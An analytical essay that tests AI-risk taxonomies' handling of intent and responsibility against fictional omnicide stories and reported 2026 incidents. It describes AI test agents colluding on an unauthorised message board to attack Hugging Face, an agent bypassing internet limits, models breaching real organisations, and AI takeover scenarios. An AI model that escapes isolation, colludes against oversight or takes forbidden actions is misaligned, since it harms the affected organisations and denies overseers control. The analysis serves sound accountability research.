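The comparison is weaker for a world war than for a shooting. A single bullet connects the gunman's intent to the bystander's death. In the drone story, a long series of automated attacks comes between the first decision to kill and the death of humanity. Some leaders want to reverse the process but fear looking weak. Someone using the grades of fault in the *Model Penal Code* might say that these leaders killed their enemies purposely and everyone else recklessly, but the taxonomy puts them under the same general heading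 as terrorists who wanted everybody dead.

Critch and Russell's taxonomy has a similar effect, since it asks whether the creators meant to harm *anyone*. Both taxonomies therefore classify a limited war that escalates out of control as intentional. This is reasonable if the purpose is prevention, because a government that never attacks anyone can't start such a war, but it is less suitable for deciding how much blame the government deserves.

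### The protesters and the survivors

Under the rule about killing some people, the story meant to be unintentional may not qualify as such. Critch and Tsimerman introduce it as a case in which nobody involved has a goal of killing humans. But near the end, some of the hungry humans protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests".

The machines surely meant to kill the protesters. By then, robots in many countries were legal persons and some held elected office. If the machines were acting for an AI-led government, the intent arguably belonged to a state, and if they were acting for themselves, it belonged to AI systems.

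The best defence of the "unintentional" label is that almost everyone else starved, and the attack on the protesters didn't cause that. That defence depends on whether the protesters, who were trying to regain political control, could have won and saved the farmland. If they could have, then killing them helped to cause the famine.

The AI story has the opposite problem, because humans do a good deal of killing in it. After the two AI systems take over the internet, humans who accept them as a government fight a world war against humans who don't, and a large part of humanity dies. People on both sides meant to kill. If the later extermination counts as a result of that war, the first-match rule moves the story to one of the human categories. Critch and Tsimerman say the story involves no human intent to commit *omnicide*, but they required only an intent to kill in the drone story.

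It is also unclear whether the AI systems intend to kill the people who survive the war, because that depends on what "intend" means. The systems want material for a new generation of carbon-based machines, and human bodies contain carbon.

### Defining intention by what would change the decision

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, proposed a formal definition of intention for people and AI systems alike. You intended an outcome if guaranteeing it in advance would have removed your reason for acting as you did. More exactly, an agent that chose action *a* intended outcome *o* if there was another action *b* such that

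value of *a* ≤ value of *b* with *o* guaranteed.

The values are what the agent expects to gain, given its own beliefs. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to him, the effort and worry of starting the fire subtract 10, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 90 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

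If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100 and starting the fire only 90, so Bob would not start it. He therefore intended to get the payment. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, and he would still start the fire. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew he would.

The definition needs an extra step when someone has several reasons to act. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which Ward's group built on, gives the example of Louis, who plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella. If either death were certain to happen anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other person. Testing each death separately would therefore suggest that he meant to kill neither. The solution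 is to treat both deaths as guaranteed together and look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove his reason for acting.

Deciding what counts as a separate outcome is a harder problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Someone diverts it onto a side track that loops back to the main one, knowing it will hit a man there and stop. The person intended the collision but not the man's death if the model has them as two events, but intended the death if the model has them as one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that intention depends on the model, and accept that people may disagree about which model is right.

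### Applying the definition to the two stories

The end of the AI story resembles the trolley case. If an analyst treats "the machines obtain carbon" and "the people die" as separate events, the AI systems didn't intend the deaths, because they would still want the carbon even if the survivors were certain to die of something else. The deaths are then like the destruction of Alice's car. But if the analyst treats "turning people into fuel" as one event, the systems intended it.

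The protesters' deaths are easier to classify. If the protesters had been certain to die that morning anyway, the machines would have had no reason to attack them, so the machines intended to kill them. An analyst who considers the events in the AI story separately would therefore conclude that the machines in the "unintentional" story intended to kill the protesters, but the AI systems in the "intentional" story did not intend to kill the last survivors.

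A broader definition of intent doesn't make both labels correct. Lawyers also recognise *indirect intent*, which includes side effects that are almost certain. For example, a person who blows up a plane in flight to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers. Under this definition, the killing of the survivors is intentional, but the famine probably is too, since machines clever enough to run the world economy would know that people starve without farms.

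Both labels hold only if "intent" covers deaths that are inseparable from using people's bodies, but not deaths that follow from taking the land they need. The attack on the protesters also has to be a separate event that didn't cause the famine. This reading is defensible, since proponents of the doctrine of double effect draw a similar line between using people as a means and harming them as a side effect. But Critch and Tsimerman never state it, so someone applying their categories to a new case would have to guess.

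Many stories about misaligned AI fall close to the line between intentional and unintentional omnicide. Omnicide would be unintentional if a system used up the world's oxygen for some other purpose, and intentional if it killed everyone who might switch it off. Yet both systems could have the same goal, produced by the same training mistake. An engineer trying to prevent such mistakes would do better to treat the two cases together.

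### Testing what a real system intends

Nobody can read an AI system's reasons directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. An experimenter arranges for an outcome to happen whatever the system does, then checks whether the system behaves differently.

They applied this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. Researchers had trained one AI agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course. On the original levels, an observer could easily have thought that both agents wanted the coin.

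They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 by telling it to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user had mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. By their definition, the model intended the user to say "banana".

Another test shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. On a simple reading, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped translating once the user already knew how.

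More likely, the model hadn't recognised the French text as instructions for an explosive until the user mentioned C-4. Ward and colleagues compare this to a man who plans to murder his uncle, runs over a pedestrian on the way, and only later learns that the pedestrian was his uncle. They also consider that the model may have understood the text all along, and that the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, it may have meant to give the instructions. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the added sentence changed more than the outcome the experimenters wanted to fix.

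They proved that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition if a system meets two conditions. It must always choose the best action, however the situation changes, and it must change its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They say it is unclear how far language models meet the first condition. They also acknowledge that the test attributes intentions to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat, for instance, stops heating when a room is warm, so by this test it intends to warm the room.

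### Is it a mistake to say that AI systems intend things?

The thermostat illustrates a common objection that acting *as if* one has intentions is not the same as having them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, says that increasingly sophisticated behaviour of this kind is not evidence of real intentions. If so, better versions of the banana test would not help. The review also cites Attah, who disagrees and argues that language models may, in a weak sense, have intentions to communicate.

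*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a more limited criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it. The paper compares this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, and argues that many claims about scheming rest on anecdotes. It doesn't argue that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future systems, so better experiments could answer the criticism.

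One reply is to use words like "want" without making any claim about an inner life. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, uses "want" in a purely behaviourist sense, to predict what a system will do, whether or not the system feels anything when it fails. Predicting behaviour seems to be enough for preventing disasters. If a system stops resisting its operators once they promise not to delete it, they have learned something useful about why it resists.

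A behavioural test of intent isn't enough for blame, because it doesn't establish whether the system could understand what it did, and most people would want to know that before holding it responsible. Chin's taxonomy avoids the question by counting a sudden loss of control whether or not the system intended it.

Critch and Tsimerman list AI systems alongside states, institutions and individuals, which makes it easy to treat the AI as another culprit and stop looking for the people who helped it. In their story, a robotics company lends a social media AI a fleet of robots at a discount as a publicity stunt. An employee of another company, partly out of fear, takes a bribe and hands over the source code of its more general AI. That company had let a single employee access the code, and the social media company had let its AI order robots by email.

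Of the six types, this would probably be diffusion of responsibility, since three companies each created part of the technology. Unlike the label "intentional omnicide by AI", that classification points to the dealings between the companies, where somebody could have intervened before the AI had any power.

### Who knowingly causes harm?

Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind in April 2025, also gave the AI's state of mind a place in their taxonomy, but they ask what the AI system *knows* instead of what it intends. They define their four areas of risk as follows:

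- Misuse: the user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", and does so "against the intent of the developer".
- Misalignment: the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".
- Mistakes: the AI system produces "a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm", without knowing that they "would lead to harmful consequences that the developer did not intend".
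- Structural risks: harms "arising from multi-agent dynamics" among several people, organisations or AI systems, which nobody would have prevented "simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls".

They chose these areas because each needs different defences. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes happen because the real world is complicated. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from things like incentives and culture.

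Asking what the AI systems knew avoids the difficulty with the survivors in the omnicide story. The systems knew that turning people into fuel would kill them, and their developers presumably didn't want this, so the case is misalignment however an analyst divides up the events. The famine is less clear, because although the machines probably knew that people would starve, the famine is also a structural risk if no single change to one system or one person's behaviour would have saved the farms.

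The objection about attributing human states of mind to machines still applies here, because "knowingly" is also a mental term. Shah and colleagues use it very broadly. It covers a system that has learned an "instinctive" bias, one that has come through training to sincerely believe that its developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good, and systems that don't try to hide the harm. This breadth is useful to engineers, who want to catch all these cases, but it makes "knowingly" a much weaker term than in a criminal court.

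The definitions also depend on the developer's intent, so they don't cover harm that the developer intends. Suppose the robotics company in the omnicide story had built its own AI system to design the pathogen, and the system did exactly what the company wanted. This wouldn't be misuse, because the user and the developer are the same company. It also wouldn't be misalignment or a mistake, because the company intended the harm. If one executive could have stopped the release, it wouldn't be a structural risk either.

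Shah and colleagues say that their areas don't cover everything. A developer choosing safeguards for its own models may not need a category for malicious developers, but a regulator would. Critch and Russell put a malicious developer under criminal weaponization, and the omnicide taxonomy puts it under institutions.

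## 2024 to 2026: databases and real incidents sorted by responsibility

Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from the 74 taxonomies in their database and wanted a single classification for all of them. Some of the taxonomies described how, when or why a risk arises (they cite Critch and Russell's TASRA), while others listed hazards and harms, such as lost privacy or misinformation, without going into the causes. Neither kind was enough alone, because the causal schemes often had no place for specific harms and the lists of harms had none for broad causes. So they built one classification for causes and another for harms, and classified each risk under both if its description was detailed enough.

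"Diffusion of responsibility" means that nobody was in charge of a technology, but it doesn't specify the resulting harm, which could be a stock-market crash, mass unemployment or the end of humanity. "Loss of privacy" leaves the cause unclear instead, since a thief, a careless company or a faulty program could each expose someone's medical records.

The causal classification labels each risk by the entity that causes it, the intent and the timing. The coders first tried to label the "cause" of each risk, but found the word too broad to apply. They changed it to "actor". An expert objected that this confused AI agents with AI tools, and gave the example of guns, which people use to kill but which are not actors. The coders then settled on "entity", which can be a human, an AI system or "other".

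### Where the six types went

The published tables label each taxonomy as a whole, so they don't show which labels each of TASRA's six types received. The coders attributed some TASRA risks to humans and others to AI, and labeled some intentional and others unintentional. They didn't use the label "other" for either entity or intent.

This is a strange result for a taxonomy that begins with diffusion of responsibility, but the label "human" doesn't distinguish one company from a thousand companies acting independently. A coder who sees that people released the technology can choose "human", and the record then won't show that no one was in charge.

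The definitions also merge types that Critch and Russell separate. Criminal weaponization, state weaponization and willful indifference would all be coded as human and intentional, the last because expected side effects count as intentional. The two types in which the creators are surprised would be coded as unintentional, though one coder might attribute them to the company that released the product and another to the product itself.

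TASRA's types are easier to trace in the classification of harms, where TASRA appears under four of the 24 kinds. Slattery and colleagues cite it under weapons and mass harm for terrorism, and under competitive dynamics for pollution and mental illness caused by profit-seeking developers. They put its lab leaks and addictive products under lack of capability or robustness. They also mark TASRA under governance failure, which may be where they put diffusion of responsibility.

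TASRA has no mark under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", the heading for misalignment, or under multi-agent risks, which only 7 percent of the taxonomies cover. Yet Critch and Russell discuss systems that deceive their users or avoid being switched off, and their best-known story is about automated companies trading with one another. The coders followed a rule to record risks as the authors presented them, without inferring anything further. Critch and Russell present these systems as failures by their creators, so a researcher who searched the database for misalignment would miss them.

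### Whose intention counts

Slattery and colleagues classed 35 percent of the risks as intentional and 35 percent as unintentional. For the other 30 percent, the original authors had left the intention unclear. The split is even overall but varies widely between kinds of risk, as these examples show. The remaining percentages in each example are "other".

| Kind of risk | Caused by humans | Caused by AI | Intentional | Unintentional |
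|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 76% | 14% | 85% | 3% |
| Competitive dynamics | 65% | 10% | 40% | 45% |
| Governance failure | 55% | 17% | 3% | 53% |
| Environmental harm | 29% | 46% | 10% | 67% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 18% | 66% | 5% | 72% |
| Multi-agent risks | 6% | 66% | 28% | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 8% | 74% | 52% | 14% |

More than half of the misalignment risks are coded as intentional, and in nearly all of these cases the coders attributed the intention to the AI system rather than its developers. When they first adapted Yampolskiy's table, they had matched his "independently" column, for systems that become dangerous by themselves, with *unintentional* harm. In the final version, the intention belongs to whichever entity causes the risk, so a risk can count as intentional even if the developers created it by accident.

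The 35 percent figure includes intentional actions by AI as well as side effects that people expected but didn't want, so it isn't the share of AI risk that comes from malice. The more detailed figures add up to about 23 percent for intentional human actions and at least 8 percent for intentional actions by AI. All these figures are shares of what people have written about, so a risk that appears in ten taxonomies can count ten times, even if it has never happened.

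The figures for environmental harm are odd in a different way, because the coders attributed this harm to AI more often than to humans, although people decide where to build data centres and how to cool them. The coders presumably followed sources that used shorthand such as "AI consumes electricity". An accountability-based taxonomy would need to identify who approved the data centre.

Slattery and colleagues did not measure whether different people would choose the same labels. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. In an early trial, two reviewers agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 papers, but this did not test the labels. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders can use the classifications reliably. Such a test matters more for the intent label than for most, because two of the coders had found an earlier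 definition of intent too vague.

### What news reports reveal about intent

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied similar labels to events that journalists had reported. It began with about 683 million records, mostly English and Chinese news articles, and used keywords and a language model to find reports of harm or danger from AI. It then grouped reports of the same event, which left 264,776 reports of 54,386 incidents from 2016 to 2025. Nearly 30 percent of the incidents had only one report, while the most heavily covered had 151.

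Each incident gets one label for the entity (AI or human), one for intent (intentional or unintentional) and one for timing (before or after deployment). A language model proposed labels for a sample of 2,285 incidents, using summaries of five news reports for each. Two experts then checked every incident independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

Zhang and colleagues report agreement between the experts as a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

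κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people would agree on half the cases by chance and actually agree on 87 percent, kappa is (0.87 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.74, which researchers usually consider substantial agreement. But the figure covers the labelling as a whole, and intent may well be harder to agree on than timing. The experts were also correcting labels suggested by a machine, and two people who start from the same suggestion tend to agree more often than two who start without one.

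Zhang and colleagues then trained a language model on part of the sample and used it to label all 54,386 incidents. On the incidents they held back for testing, it matched the experts' intent label 78 percent of the time. At that rate, about 11,800 incidents in the full dataset would have the wrong intent label.

These errors needn't cancel out. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 incidents are intentional, and that a model gets 90 percent of these right but only 30 percent of the unintentional ones. It is then right 78 percent of the time overall, but it labels only 1,400 incidents as unintentional when the true number is 2,000. Something like this may be happening in RiskNet, where the model's F1 score for intent is only 0.54. An F1 score falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms, and a score far below the accuracy often means that the model handles the rarer label badly.

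A news report can be good evidence of some intentions. If a caller imitates a woman's son with a cloned voice and asks her to send money, his intent is clear from what he did. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation are among the most common kinds of incident in RiskNet, at nearly 12 percent. For cases like these, labels based on news reports can reliably distinguish deliberate harm from other incidents.

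It is much less useful for separating an honest mistake from willful indifference. On the day a product hurts someone, journalists rarely know what the company's directors had heard about the product. A label for the 2010 flash crash based on that week's newspapers would have missed Navinder Sarao's deception. RiskNet's label for intent has no separate value for a harm that someone foresaw but did not want.

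Users' intentions are a further difficulty. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) distinguish them from the intentions of the system's builders. A builder who tunes a system for harmful abilities has made something like a weapon, whereas a general-purpose system is more like a hammer, which a user can use on a nail or a person. They note that a user's intentions are often hard to discern and can change over time. When an incident involves both a careless builder and a malicious user, RiskNet can record the intent of only one of them.

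Zhang and colleagues' selection criteria also make diffusion of responsibility harder to find. To group reports reliably, they keep only those with an identifiable central actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place, and set aside more general reports as discussion. In a sample of 2,000 news reports about AI, people classed 193 as reports of specific harmful events and 407 as discussions of risk. If hundreds of companies contributed to a slow rise in unemployment, it would probably appear only among the discussions.

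The dataset can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues recommend using it to compare large numbers of incidents, and warn that its labels are not legal or moral judgments on individual incidents. An investigator needs better evidence than five summaries to assign a single case to one of the six types.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into real organisations. TASRA covers only harm on the scale of a whole society, and none of these incidents did that much harm. They therefore can't show how likely TASRA's disaster scenarios are, but they are a good test of whether anyone can answer its questions about a real company.

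In the largest incident, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation was scoring them, rather than to steal the answers.

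One company created all of these agents, so this case is not diffusion of responsibility under TASRA, even though hundreds of agents worked together. TASRA's first question is about the people who created the technology, not how many agents they created.

The second question, whether the creators expected a major impact on society, is harder. OpenAI certainly expects its models to change society, but it presumably expected this evaluation to affect nothing outside the test. If "the technology" means the agents as OpenAI was running them in July, the case is Type 2, where Critch and Russell put laboratory leaks. If it means the underlying model, the third question applies.

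That question is whether OpenAI expected a substantial risk. It knew that its models could be dangerous at hacking, since in February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cyber capability as a precaution, which helps explain why it was running such tests. But the relevant risk is the one it expected to remain after its safeguards, so the case would look like willful indifference only if someone who could stop the evaluation had learned that the isolation was unreliable and let the evaluation continue.

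OpenAI's supervision was evidently poor, because the company took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. Poor supervision suggests negligence, which isn't one of TASRA's criteria.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, as it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused further work with its most capable models.

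By September, OpenAI could no longer claim that it had never imagined an agent getting out, so the July and September incidents could belong to different types even if the agents behaved identically. But OpenAI had also had two months to strengthen its controls, and it may have thought the remaining risk was small. Investigators would need to know what its staff had written about those controls when they decided to resume training.

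An engineer can learn things that TASRA's questions don't cover by asking what the agents were doing. Slattery and colleagues describe "collusion", in which AI agents cooperate in ways nobody wanted and get round safeguards. The unauthorised message board fits this description well, and testing each agent alone would not have revealed it. If METR is right about the motive, developers should also look at how their evaluations reward agents for studying the scoring. About 500 agents did not join the attack, so researchers could compare them with those that did.

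The agents' beliefs affect the agent-centric classification too. Under the Google DeepMind definitions, the break-in was misalignment if the agents knew they were harming a real company against OpenAI's wishes. If they thought Hugging Face was part of the exercise, it was closer to a mistake. In RiskNet, a labeller would have to choose between two accurate descriptions, that an AI attacked intentionally or that a company unintentionally let it happen.

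### Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally, and malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

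Anthropic created the models, so this case also passes the first question. But the models did harm because of how the test was configured, and they might have harmed nobody in a properly closed network. The people who configure a test need not work for the developer. François and colleagues argue that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model.

If a contractor set up a test, the developer could say that it supplied the model for use under safe conditions. The contractor could reply that it followed the developer's instructions and could not have known what the model would do. TASRA's questions are about whoever created the AI technology, which favours the contractor. As with developers and users, it would be simpler to go through the questions once for each company.

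Other schemes also omit the contractor. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the survey of 272 experts, divides responsibility among seven roles. These include developers, deployers, infrastructure providers, users and those who make or enforce rules, but not companies that test somebody else's model. The survey's measures of responsibility could also conflict in such a case, because a contractor might contribute most to a breach through a careless setting while the developer knew far more about what the model could do.

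Whether the breaches were a mistake or a known risk depends largely on when somebody first noticed one. If nobody noticed until July, the people in charge could have believed throughout that the tests were closed, and all three breaches would be Type 2 or Type 3. If a manager had learned of the first breach in the spring and allowed similar tests to continue, the later breaches would be closer to Type 4.

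Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The pause and the disclosure are evidence that the company was not indifferent from that point on, but they don't show what it expected in April.

The involvement of three different models matters to an engineer. If only one had breached a real organisation, the engineer would naturally suspect a fault in its training. Because several did, the shared test conditions look more important, though the models may also have shared a training method. The engineer would want to know whether the models had any sign that their targets were real. If a model attacks everything within reach because its instructions tell it to, it is following instructions, however badly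 the test turns out. But if it recognises a real company and carries on, the model itself has a problem, which a better configuration would hide without fixing.

### The Medicare files and the official inquiries

In another 2026 case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI created the agent, but the rest of the classification depends on who gave it the task and what limits they set. If it was in a test or a training run, OpenAI was responsible for both. If a customer was using it, investigators would also have to establish what the customer intended, including whether they asked for the private files or only for public statistics.

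Before 20 July, OpenAI could more easily say it hadn't expected its agents to enter other organisations' systems. After that date, it would have to explain why it thought its new precautions were enough. An agent-centric investigator would ask whether the agent recognised that the files were private. If it did, better training might prevent a repeat, but if it didn't, clearer signals about what it was allowed to open might help more.

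METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Its work can help explain why they attacked Hugging Face, but it isn't designed to establish what OpenAI's managers expected. The official inquiries in the United States are better placed to do that. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

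The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the incident can't have been the original reason for it.

Either inquiry could ask OpenAI what its staff told their managers before July about how isolated these tests were. The agents' own messages are unlikely to include that information.
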